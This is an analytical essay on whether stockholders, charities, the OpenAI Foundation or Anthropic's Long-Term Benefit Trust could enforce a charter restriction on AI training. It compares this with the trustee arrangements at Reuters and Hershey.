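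The timing of the gifts is also uncertain. A general promise to give to unnamed charities is hard to enforce, and similar promises have been slow to produce gifts. Members of the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to donate at least half of their wealth. But the combined wealth of its original American members has grown by 283%, according to a think tank's report cited in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Until Anthropic's founders give away or sell their stock, they remain exposed to the share price.

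The founders also have a reason to keep their stock. They control the company's general vote through a limited liability company, and a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. So a founder may keep the stock to protect the mission, to keep power, or because they expect the price to rise.

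The founders could sue as stockholders, since each owns far more than the $2 million in stock needed for a balancing suit. Together they would not need to, because they run the company and could cancel the training run. A more plausible plaintiff is one founder whom the other six have overruled. That founder would know what the company was training, which an outside stockholder would struggle to find out.

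### Employees who give get votes

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program that matches their gifts of stock, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee gives and one for each share a newer employee gives, as UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports, citing TechCrunch. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion.

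A company match makes the share price matter more to an employee who pledges shares to charity. Suppose a longer-serving engineer pledges 10,000 shares and the company adds 30,000. Her charities would receive stock worth $3.3 million at the offer price. If a halt to training cut the price by a fifth, they would lose about $664,000, four times what they would lose without the match.

Employees other than the co-founders also receive Class E stock, which has no claim on profits and votes only on a few matters. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and these votes can help the founders overrule Anthropic's trust on some questions. This gives more say to people who have shown that they don't want all the money for themselves, but also to those whose chosen causes would lose the most from a halt. An employee who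 had pledged nothing and cared only that the company kept its charter would have almost no Class E vote.

Class E stock could still help someone sue. The right to sue under § 124 belongs to "a stockholder", whether or not the stock is worth anything. On that wording, an employee with one Class E share could sue. Winning could not lower the value of that share, but it could lower the value of her other stock, and she would probably fear for her job if she sued. Employees who hold only options would be in a weaker position, because they do not own the shares until they exercise the options.

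### Why the company's own fund won't sue

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 5% of the company's shares, or nearly 850 million. The company has said the fund might give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers displaced by AI. The fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

The fund gains from a higher share price in two ways. Its existing shares become more valuable, and the board may add another 2% of the company's stock each time Anthropic's value rises by half. UA.News reports that the first of these steps comes at a share price of $124.50. At the offer price, the fund's 850 million shares were worth about $71 billion. If the price reached $124.50 and the board added the 2%, roughly 340 million shares, the fund's stake would be worth about $148 billion. A 50% rise in the share price would then more than double the money available for good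 causes.

The fund holds Class N stock, which has no general vote. Holding Class A stock instead would make little difference, because Delaware law bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the fund could sue Anthropic only if the people in charge of Anthropic let it. When the fund sells shares to pay for its gifts, the shares generally become Class A stock, and the buyer, who will usually be an ordinary investor, gets both a vote and an independent right to sue.

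| Holder of Anthropic stock | Vote | Could it sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | One vote per Class A share, plus joint control of the Class F share | Yes, but they already run the company |
| Employees who have pledged stock | One vote per Class A share, plus Class E votes on limited matters | Yes, if they own shares and not only options |
| Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters | Only with Anthropic's consent |
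| Independent charities that receive stock | One vote per Class A share, none on general matters for Class N | Yes, if suing fits their purpose |

Press accounts of these pledges do not mention any promise not to sue. An employee's stock agreement could contain such a promise or require private arbitration of disputes, even if the charter mentions neither.

### Charities that depend on the stock

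Donating stock also transfers the right to sue that comes with it. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they keep that right for now. Later, some will give through donor-advised funds, accounts run by a charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. That charity would then decide whether to sue, and it has little reason to keep the stock for long.

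Independent charities that keep their stock have duties to their own causes. The trustees of a malaria charity with $100 million of Anthropic stock would find it hard to justify a lawsuit that cost the charity $20 million. They could argue that an AI disaster would harm the people the charity serves, but the charity exists to prevent malaria, and somebody else could bring the suit. A charity devoted to AI safety could justify the loss much more easily.

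A safety charity may depend on rising AI stocks even if it owns none. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* reports that the largest donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, hold stock linked to AI. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the Anthropic employees' money will go to groups associated with that movement and to AI safety research. A safety group with 100 shares might therefore hesitate to sue a company whose employees fund it, even though it has almost nothing to lose on the shares.

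### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more power than any charity that holds Anthropic stock. It has a 26% stake, which was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. OpenAI announced that the warrant would pay out only if the company's share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise from the price at the restructuring would value the company at more than $5 trillion, not counting any new shares.

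The foundation's other assets are tiny compared with its stake in OpenAI. A 20% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it $26 billion at the restructuring, slightly more than the $25 billion it pledged at the same time to health research and protection against the risks of AI. The warrant gives the foundation another reason to want growth. It would pay nothing even if the share price rose ninefold, so a long pause could determine whether the foundation receives a very large payment or none.

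OpenAI has sold new stock since the restructuring, which reduces the foundation's percentage unless the foundation buys some too. If a sale gave new investors a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would shrink to 23.4%, and three such sales would shrink it to about 19%. Dilution does not weaken the foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors, because that power comes from special rights and not from the size of its stake.

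That power makes the foundation unlikely to sue. If OpenAI's directors approved a forbidden training run, the foundation could replace them faster than a court could hear the case, and its safety committee could try to halt the model's release. If the foundation did neither, it would be unlikely to go to court. Nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. If that overlap continued, many of the people deciding whether to sue would have approved the run themselves.

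The foundation has a better reason to accept a loss than a malaria charity would. Its mission covers all of humanity, so its directors could defend giving up $26 billion to stop a dangerous model. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also put a lot of money at risk, but most soon lost their seats.

OpenAI's planned listing could test the foundation's priorities. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms of the restructuring. Looser terms might add billions to the value of the foundation's stock, so if the foundation publicly opposed them, it would be putting control of the company ahead of money for its grants.

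### Early investors who worried about safety

Some of Anthropic's first investors feared advanced AI long before they bought the stock. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on AI risk for years, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety research, also invested in that round.

Tallinn has publicly supported a pause that would have applied to Anthropic, his own investment. In March 2023, he signed an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. After OpenAI's board crisis that November, he told the news outlet Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance arrangements like OpenAI's to work as intended. These statements are good evidence that he cares about more than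 the value of his shares, but they do not show that he would sue. He also had no pause clause to enforce in 2023.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, their spokesperson told the *New York Times*. KSL's report of this does not name the nonprofit. The transfer is better evidence than a pledge would be that they do not want the money for themselves. But the nonprofit can make larger grants if the stock price rises. Whether it would accept a lower price to enforce a charter restriction depends on its purpose and on who runs it.

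New stock sales also dilute early investors. An investor who owned 5% of a startup and bought no more stock would own about 2.7% after six funding rounds that each gave new investors a tenth of the company. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, and its founders now control the general vote, so an early investor with ordinary shares can do little by voting. Dilution affects the right to sue much less, because $2 million of stock is enough to bring a balancing suit at a listed company. At the offer price, that is less than 0.0002% of Anthropic's outstanding shares.

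When an early investor sells, though, the buyer may not share the seller's reasons for investing. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million when he was one of the best-known backers of effective altruism. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to pay creditors. Buyers included an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The managers had no duty to look for buyers who worried about AI.

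### Would generous holders still prefer caution?

A holder who wants money for good causes presumably also cares about the people those causes help. An AI disaster would hurt those people and destroy the stock meant to pay for their help. On this argument, a sincere donor should want the restriction enforced at about the same level of risk as the rest of society would.

In the earlier example, at a 5% risk of disaster, a breach adds about $17 billion to the expected value of the founders' $112 billion pledge, an increase of 15%, but causes $1.5 trillion of expected harm to everyone else. For the breach to look worthwhile, each extra dollar given to charity would have to do about 90 times as much good as an average dollar of harm does damage. A donor who funds cheap treatments for children in very poor countries might claim to do that much good, but a global disaster would kill many of the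 same children, so the donor would have to give the harm more weight too.

The argument is much weaker if the donor thinks the risk is small. At a risk of 0.1%, the breach adds about $22 billion to the expected value of the founders' pledge and causes $30 billion of expected harm. For the donations to offset that harm, each extra dollar given needs to do only about 1.3 times as much good as a dollar of harm does damage. In the model, a risk that low would justify the breach even without the donations. So a generous founder and a worried outsider could share the same values and still disagree about the training run because they estimate its risk differently. The founder knows more about the AI system, but has spent years building the company and would be estimating the risk of their own work.

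A founder may also think the restriction has become dangerous. Someone who shares Anthropic's view that only an industry-wide slowdown works could break a restriction on training out of concern for safety, believing that compliance would let a less careful laboratory take the lead. They might be right in a particular case. But people usually write a restriction into a charter so that it doesn't depend on the directors' judgment when breaking it is most tempting. A holder who would enforce it only when they agreed with the result adds little protection beyond the directors' own good intentions.

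### What would count as evidence

A holder's actual sacrifices reveal more about their motives than a pledge does. Anthropic has made some, limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and choosing not to build image and video generators, although it considers them commercially attractive. But management made both decisions freely, and the second left more computing power for the company's other research. Neither shows how the founders would act if a rule forbade the training run their business plan depended on.

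Outsiders could learn more from votes. If stockholders proposed adding a pause clause to the charter, the founders' company would have to vote its 50.1% for or against it. A Class E vote on a safety question could also show employees' priorities, if the result became public. An employee who publicly objected to a training run while still holding stock would give stronger evidence than one who objected after selling.

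A refusal to sell is harder to interpret. A holder who rejected a high offer from a buyer planning to abandon the mission would be resisting the drift that Hart and Zingales predict. But any optimistic investor would keep the stock as its price climbs.

A charity that wanted to be a credible enforcer could sell nearly all its stock, invest the money outside AI and keep a single share. It would then lose almost nothing if the share price fell, and it could still bring a direct suit under § 124 to stop a forbidden training run. But it could no longer bring a balancing suit on its own, and it would miss any further gains on the stock it had sold. A charity that mainly wanted more money for its grants would be reluctant to sell while the price was rising.

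## What could Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do about a breach?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, holds one share that pays nothing. Like a charity that had sold all but one of its Anthropic shares, the trust would therefore lose little by suing. Its share also lets it elect most of Anthropic's directors, so it could try to stop a forbidden training run by changing the board, without going to court.

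A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public has no direct way to hold them to account. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the company's reason for creating the trust. Anthropic wanted people with no money at stake to choose most of the directors.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's designers. Its trustees pursue a stated purpose that follows Anthropic's own. No private person can claim to have lost money through their neglect, so the designers had to give someone else the power to enforce the trust.

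Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None may have a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. They consult Anthropic when they choose new trustees.

The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that their involvement could help preserve the mission or could raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

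The trust's single Class T share has no claim on profits, and the trustees cannot sell it. The trust and its trustees would therefore lose no money if Anthropic's share price fell, but they would also have no financial reason to stop a dangerous training run.

### Who fills the seven seats

| Seats on the board | Who elects and removes the directors |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |
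| 3 | Stockholders in a general vote, where the founders' Class F share has 50.1% |

The trust fully controls three of the seven board seats, one short of a majority. Most accounts give it four, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, reports a limit on one of them. The trust nominates that director, but needs the agreement of the nominating committee, which vets board candidates, to appoint or remove the person. The founders will probably control the committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

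The founders hold their Class F share through a company in which each of the seven has one vote. A majority of them normally decides how the share votes, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot vote it alone. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Selling new stock does not reduce the founders' voting power, because the share's weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

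The founders start to lose the share if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without payment after another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total. The trust can keep its right to appoint directors after that, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Could the trust sue?

The trustees can replace the directors they control as soon as they lose confidence in them, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. That is a large advantage at Anthropic, where a plaintiff could rely only on the word "responsibly."

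If the trust sued over the balancing requirement instead, it would almost certainly fail to meet the ownership threshold. It owns one share, and 2% of Anthropic is about 265 million shares. The trustees could argue that their share must be worth more than the alternative minimum of $2 million because it elects most of the board, but § 367 measures market value, and the share has no market because the trust cannot sell it.

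A donor could help the trust meet the share ownership threshold for suing by giving it 24,100 Class A shares, worth about $2 million at the offer price. The trust would lose about $400,000 if the price fell by a fifth, but the trustees would lose nothing personally. The trust could instead sue alongside a stockholder who already meets the threshold.

Anthropic could in theory have issued the trust about 270 million Class T shares, enough to make up 2% of all the company's stock. A court might still object that worthless shares do not satisfy a rule meant for holders with an appreciable stake. In September 2026, Anthropic instead reduced the trust's holding from 1,000 shares to one by combining them.

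The trust would do much better with a suit under § 124 to stop an act beyond the company's power. That section requires only that the plaintiff be "a stockholder", which the trust is. The trust has held stock for years, so the company could not accuse it of buying a share just to sue. If the court treated the suit as direct, the trust would not have to show that it represented investors who want profit.

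Anthropic's charter has no flat prohibition for the trust to enforce, and the trustees cannot add one. Directors elected by the trust could propose an amendment, but the founders could defeat it with their 50.1%.

The trust would have its strongest case in a suit over its own votes. If it removed a director and Anthropic refused to recognize the removal, the trust could sue under Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly sits on the board. The court hears these cases quickly, and the trustees would not need to show that the training run was dangerous or forbidden.

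The Class T share pays no dividends that could fund a lawsuit. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company must pay for the trustees' lawyers and experts, especially when the trustees are opposing the company. If it does not have to, a $1 million lawsuit would depend on donors. Founders who wanted an independent trust could give it enough money in advance to hire its own staff and go to court.

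### Stopping the run through the board

Suppose Anthropic's charter contained the flat prohibition from the first example, all seven directors approved a run that broke it, and the trustees wanted to stop the run.

The trustees would first have to find out about the breach. The charter in force before the listing gave the trust advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Neither obviously covers training a model or selling customers access to it. The trustees would probably have to hear about a breach from an employee or from one of the directors they had elected.

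Directors can see far more of a company's records than an ordinary stockholder can under § 220. But in this example, the trust's directors approved the run and may see no reason to warn anyone. Without an agreement to share information, their duty to protect the company's secrets could also limit what they tell the trustees.

The trustees then have to judge what they have learned. After reading the prospectus, thezvi thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was an early trustee but left in 2024. If the prohibition depended on a difficult capability test, the trustees would need technical advisers who did not work for Anthropic. They would need much less help if the prohibition only required an outside review, because they could ask to see the reviewer's report.

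Once the trustees are convinced of a breach, they can warn the board. Their role includes advising the board and management. A warning might be enough, because three of the directors would know the trustees could remove them. But a warning would also give the founders time to prepare a response.

If the warning fails, the trustees can remove three directors. In Delaware, a stockholder who holds an entire class of stock can often act by signing a written consent, unless the charter forbids it, so the removals might take a day. Finding replacements would take longer, because the new directors would be joining a company worth more than $1 trillion during a fight over its most important product, and some stockholders might sue them. The trustees could save time by getting candidates to agree in advance to serve.

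Three new directors still need the vote of the director in the shared seat to stop the run by 4–3. If that director sides with the founders, the run continues, and the trust cannot replace the director without the nominating committee's consent. If the shared seat is empty, the board could tie 3–3. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If Anthropic kept that rule, the run would probably continue after a tie as well.

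The trustees might persuade one of the three other directors, since a founder may also worry about the run. But the trust would then be relying on persuasion, which it could have tried without replacing any directors.

If the new board votes to stop the breach, the trustees cannot order Anthropic's staff to comply, and they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei if he refuses. A company spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives the same reading of the prospectus. But the board can dismiss Amodei, so the trust could still bring about his removal if four directors agreed.

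The board would also have to establish that the decision was its to make. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring Anthropic to defer to its board on releasing a dangerous model. Delaware law puts directors in charge of a company unless its charter provides otherwise, so a majority of the board could take the decision away from management. The board would be safer if it passed a clear resolution on training and release before a dispute began.

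If Anthropic contested the removals, the trustees could go to court under § 225. Judges in these cases often order a company to continue only its ordinary business until they rule. Anthropic would argue that training models is its ordinary business, so the trustees would need an order that specifically paused the training run. Without that order, even a six-week case could be too slow. If Anthropic did not contest the removals and the trustees had replacements ready, they might stop a three-month run they discovered early.

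Stockholders who lost money when the run stopped could sue the new directors for giving up profit. Section 365(b) would protect those directors well if they had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The same rule makes it hard to sue a board for neglecting safety. Under a flat prohibition, the directors could also point out that they had no power to let the run continue.

### Could the staff reverse the decision?

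Winning the board vote might not end the dispute. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after employees threatened to leave. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not.

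Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less certain. She told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. At the time, the trust elected only one of five directors. Her answer is more convincing now because the trust has gained more seats and employees' stock has become far more valuable.

A clear charter restriction would make an employee revolt harder to justify. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and many employees never learned what he had supposedly done. Anthropic's new directors could point to the exact clause and the missing review. Employees who disagreed with the clause might still leave.

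### Who can make the trustees act?

The trustees might do nothing, perhaps because they believe management's assurances or fear causing a collapse. Anyone who wants to force them to act needs the right to enforce the trust agreement.

In 2023, the trust's designers said Anthropic can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a "sufficient percentage" of the company for long enough. Anthropic has not published the percentage or the period.

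Anthropic is unlikely to enforce its charter in the example, because the board that approved the run would decide whether the company sued. The founders have owned stock since the start and together hold about 13% of the company, including some options, but they lead the company that is breaking its charter. Amazon and Google have also owned stock for years, and either might qualify to sue if non-voting stock counts, but both would lose a great deal if the run stopped.

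People who bought stock in November 2026 have not owned it for long. An early investor who cared about safety, such as Tallinn, might meet the time requirement but own too little stock to qualify. The people who can enforce the trust are therefore mainly those who profit when the trustees stay quiet.

Some critics feared that these stockholders could use the enforcement power to control the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued more broadly that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Defenders of the enforcement clause replied that such clauses are normal in Delaware and that this one matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules.

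A purpose trust needs someone to enforce it, but the power to enforce an agreement does not by itself include the power to rewrite it. Judges usually leave a trustee's decision alone unless the trustee acted in bad faith or exceeded their powers, so a stockholder could not win simply by showing that the trustees had lowered the share price.

But the trustees' task is to make sure the company combines profit with its mission. A stockholder could accuse them of ignoring profit if they elected directors to halt Anthropic's most valuable project. That argument would be weak if the charter flatly prohibited the project. It would be stronger under Anthropic's actual charter, though the stockholder would still find it hard to win. Even a weak lawsuit could frighten trustees who had no money for lawyers.

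The same deference protects inactive trustees. A stockholder who wanted them to stop the run would have to show more than that they were too cautious about using their power. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the others can also decline to re-elect a colleague who does nothing, but that does not help if all five agree to wait.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic has also described a "failsafe" that lets stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The company did not give the required percentage when it announced the trust in 2023. Critics later found a figure of 85% in an older version of Anthropic's charter.

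*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the clause, which allowed approval in either of two ways. Holders of 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock, could approve. So could the founders, together with holders of half of the Series A preferred stock and holders of 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The post's author was unsure whether this was the failsafe Anthropic had described or whether the trust agreement contained a different one.

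The charter changed again before the listing. The blogger loops found no provision in the September 2026 version that let other stockholders override the trust. One clause allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agreed. The blogger concluded that any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement.

Under Delaware law, a charter amendment that takes away the special rights of a class of stock normally needs that class's approval. The trust holds all the Class T stock, so it could block such an amendment. To get around the trustees, Anthropic would need a provision written in advance, such as a rule that the Class T stock loses its special rights if certain stockholders vote to remove them.

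The listed company's arrangements differ from both earlier versions. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees use their Class E votes to support them. Those votes expire when the founders' Class F share does.

The 85% figure comes from a private company's charter, written before the founders' and employees' classes of stock existed. It is not the current rule, so it does not conflict with the vote of founders and employees. If Anthropic had kept an 85% vote, the founders' Class F share would supply 50.1 percentage points, and they would need 34.9 of the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. Outside investors could not reach 85% without the founders.

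The new arrangement better protects the trust from outside investors, because Amazon and Google have no general votes and public stockholders cannot outvote the founders. But it offers little protection if the founders want a run that the charter forbids. If most employees supported them, as most OpenAI employees supported Altman, the founders could try to take away the trust's powers before its new directors stopped the run.

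The larger the majority of employee votes the founders need, the harder it would be for them to disable this safeguard. They would also have to explain publicly why they had disabled it after advertising it to investors. That could deter them in a close case, but less so if they sincerely believed the trustees were wrong.

### What the trustees have done

The trustees have mainly used their power to appoint directors. The original plan let the trust choose one of five directors at first, and later three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

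That majority lasted less than seven weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, with Dario Amodei able to break ties. The trust had not filled the seat by 7 October, more than four months later, which is longer than many training runs would take.

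The trust's other directors before the listing were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. None of the trust's three remaining directors came from AI safety research. They may still be well suited to overseeing management, and Narasimhan has run a company that cannot sell a new drug until outside regulators review its tests. But their appointments fit thezvi's view of the trust as a body for good corporate governance.

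The trustees are not known to have removed a director, sued Anthropic or forced it to stop training a model. Perhaps they have never needed to because management took their advice, but outsiders have little way to check. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions but operates under terms Anthropic has not disclosed.

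The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on whether to release Mythos. Their advice would be stronger evidence of influence if management had wanted to do something else. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, so the trustees did not have to decide whether to replace directors to stop a wider release.

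## How have trustee-held shares worked at other companies?

Trustees at some older companies have had to choose between the company's stated purpose and a deal worth billions of dollars, a choice that, as far as is known, Anthropic's trustees haven't faced. These older arrangements differ in whether the trustee gains when the company does well and in what the trustee can do if it objects.

| Holder | Does it profit from the company? | Main power |
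|---|---|---|
| Reuters trustees | Hardly, since they hold one share | Special votes against a buyer, and a veto over any sale of the news business |
| Hershey Trust | Yes, the stock is most of its wealth | A majority of the votes |
| Foundation with a veto share | No | A veto over a sale or a change of purpose |
| Danish industrial foundation | Yes, the profits pay for its charity | Usually enough votes to choose the directors |
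| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | A vote on four of the seven directors |

None of these holders relies mainly on going to court. But each owns stock, so any of them could bring a § 124 suit if its company were a Delaware corporation.

### One share at Reuters

In 1941, the owners of the news agency Reuters wanted to sell half of it to newspaper proprietors. They worried about wartime censorship and propaganda, so they signed an agreement containing what became the Reuters Trust Principles. Under the first principle, Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". Others require it to stay independent and unbiased, and to keep expanding so that it remains a leading news agency.

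When the owners were preparing to sell shares to the public in 1984, Lord Grimond complained in the House of Lords that the agreement was legally only a contract between the owners, who could abolish it. The agreement also gave the Lord Chief Justice a role in appointing trustees, but a government spokesman replied that there was no record of anyone having asked him. Grimond, a former trustee of the *Guardian* newspapers, argued that trustees needed a real sanction, which a single share could provide (Hansard, 1984).

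Reuters adopted that idea the same year. It set up a separate company, whose directors are the trustees, and issued it one Founders Share. That share let the trustees limit any stockholder to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution. A stockholder who exceeded the limit would lose their votes until the Reuters board sold the excess. The trustees claim in their own history that they defeated several attacks on Reuters' independence by refusing to relax the limit (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018)).

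One of those episodes reportedly involved Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner, who was also a Reuters director. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who chaired the trustees from 2013, said that Murdoch's stake had passed 15%, that the trustees told him to sell or they would sell for him, and that he sold. Ellemann-Jensen heard the story from his predecessor and told it in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters manager. If the story is accurate, the trustees enforced a clear limit against a powerful man, but Reuters and its other stockholders gave up very little as a result.

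The Founders Share now works mainly through votes. If someone the trustees have not approved acquires 15% of the voting shares, or anyone tries to take control by acquiring 30%, the share gains enough votes to cancel out that person's votes or to decide any resolution.

### The Thomson takeover

In May 2007, the Canadian information company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for about $17 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. This would clearly put Reuters in the hands of "one interest, group or faction".

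The Reuters trustees could have stopped the company's deal with Thomson. Niall FitzGerald of Reuters told investors that the deal would not have gone ahead without them, according to Thomson Corporation's *Thomson-Reuters Conference Call* (2007). The trustees announced their support on the same day the companies announced the deal, which closed in April 2008.

In return, Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles, which would now cover the whole combined company. It also agreed not to transfer its shares to anyone who had not accepted the principles, unless the trustees consented. If the family's stake ever falls to 35% or below, the trustees regain their earlier rights against Woodbridge.

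Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism* (2007) reports that Reuters journalists' unions were angry and asked why anyone should respect the remaining principles if the trustees waived the ownership limit for one family. A British union official called the safeguards "worthless" in Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007).

Ellemann-Jensen defended the decision by citing a different principle, that Reuters should remain a leading news agency. He said it no longer had the resources to do so. He remembered the Impressionist paintings disappearing from the boardroom, and then Reuters selling the building. He argued that if the trustees had refused, the company would have continued "down the drain".

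Graves, a former Reuters correspondent, doubts this account in a reply titled *Principles and power*. While the deal was being put together, Reuters' chief executive announced the company's strongest six months of sales and installations in more than five years. One good half-year does not prove that Reuters could have kept up with Bloomberg, its main rival, for another decade. But Ellemann-Jensen explained the decision six years later, and it is hard to tell how desperate Reuters looked to the trustees in 2007.

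The trustees' quick public consent is weak evidence against them, since Thomson had made its proposal earlier that year and they could consider it in private. Better evidence comes from 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to funds managed by the private equity firm Blackstone, and the trustees agreed to change the arrangements protecting the principles. The Baron's *Safeguarding Reuters* reports that the new company promised to pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for news for 30 years, or nearly $10 billion in total. The trustees also gained the right to veto any future sale of the news business.

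So the trustees have used their power mostly to bargain. That was probably good judgment if their purpose was to keep an independent news agency in business, because supplying news to the media had lost money for years. But bargaining works only when the other side can offer something that serves the trustees' purpose, as money can for a news agency. If an AI company's charter forbids training a model until an outside reviewer has examined it, a larger safety budget does not make it acceptable to skip the review.

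The bargain also left the trustees dependent on the family they were supposed to restrain. They cannot use their special votes against Woodbridge while the family controls it, so they would have to enforce its promises as a contract. An interviewer for The Baron suggested to Ellemann-Jensen that the Thomson deal showed the trustees could not block a sale that both sides wanted. After a long pause, he said, "You've got a point there, of course", but insisted that they could have refused.

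The rules made it easy for the trustees to consent. They could waive the 15% limit, and the duty to expand gave them a respectable reason to do so. Founders who want a training ban to stay in force despite a tempting offer should give the trustees the power to enforce it but not to waive it. Lifting the ban would then require amending the charter. That would be slower if the ban became outdated, but the stockholders would have to vote on it openly.

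### The attempt to sell Hershey

Unlike the Reuters trustees, who had no large financial stake in the Thomson deal, the Hershey Trust had a fortune invested in the company it controlled. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker's founder, set up the trust to support a school for underprivileged children. In 2002, the trust owned about a third of Hershey Foods and had about three-quarters of the votes.

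That July, the trust announced that it was exploring a sale of its stake because it had a duty to diversify and protect its assets, according to Education Week (2002). The gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, which made the trust's one-third stake worth about $4.2 billion of its reported $5.9 billion in total assets. The trustees had a sensible financial reason to sell, since a bad decade for Hershey could have seriously hurt the school.

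Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale, as did residents and alumni of the school. Fisher warned that the town could lose jobs and tax revenue, and asked a court to decide whether the sale needed court approval. The trust's lawyer replied that Fisher was exceeding his authority, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*.

In September, Judge Warren Morgan temporarily barred the trust from making any agreement that could commit it to a sale, according to the appeal court's opinion in *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The appeal court upheld the order, though most legal experts following the case had expected it to overturn the order (Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*). The trustees then settled and voted against selling, according to Komoroski's law article on the case.

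Even so, Morgan called members of the trust's board "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve" in an October opinion quoted by Just Food. He also ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it ever planned to sell its controlling stake.

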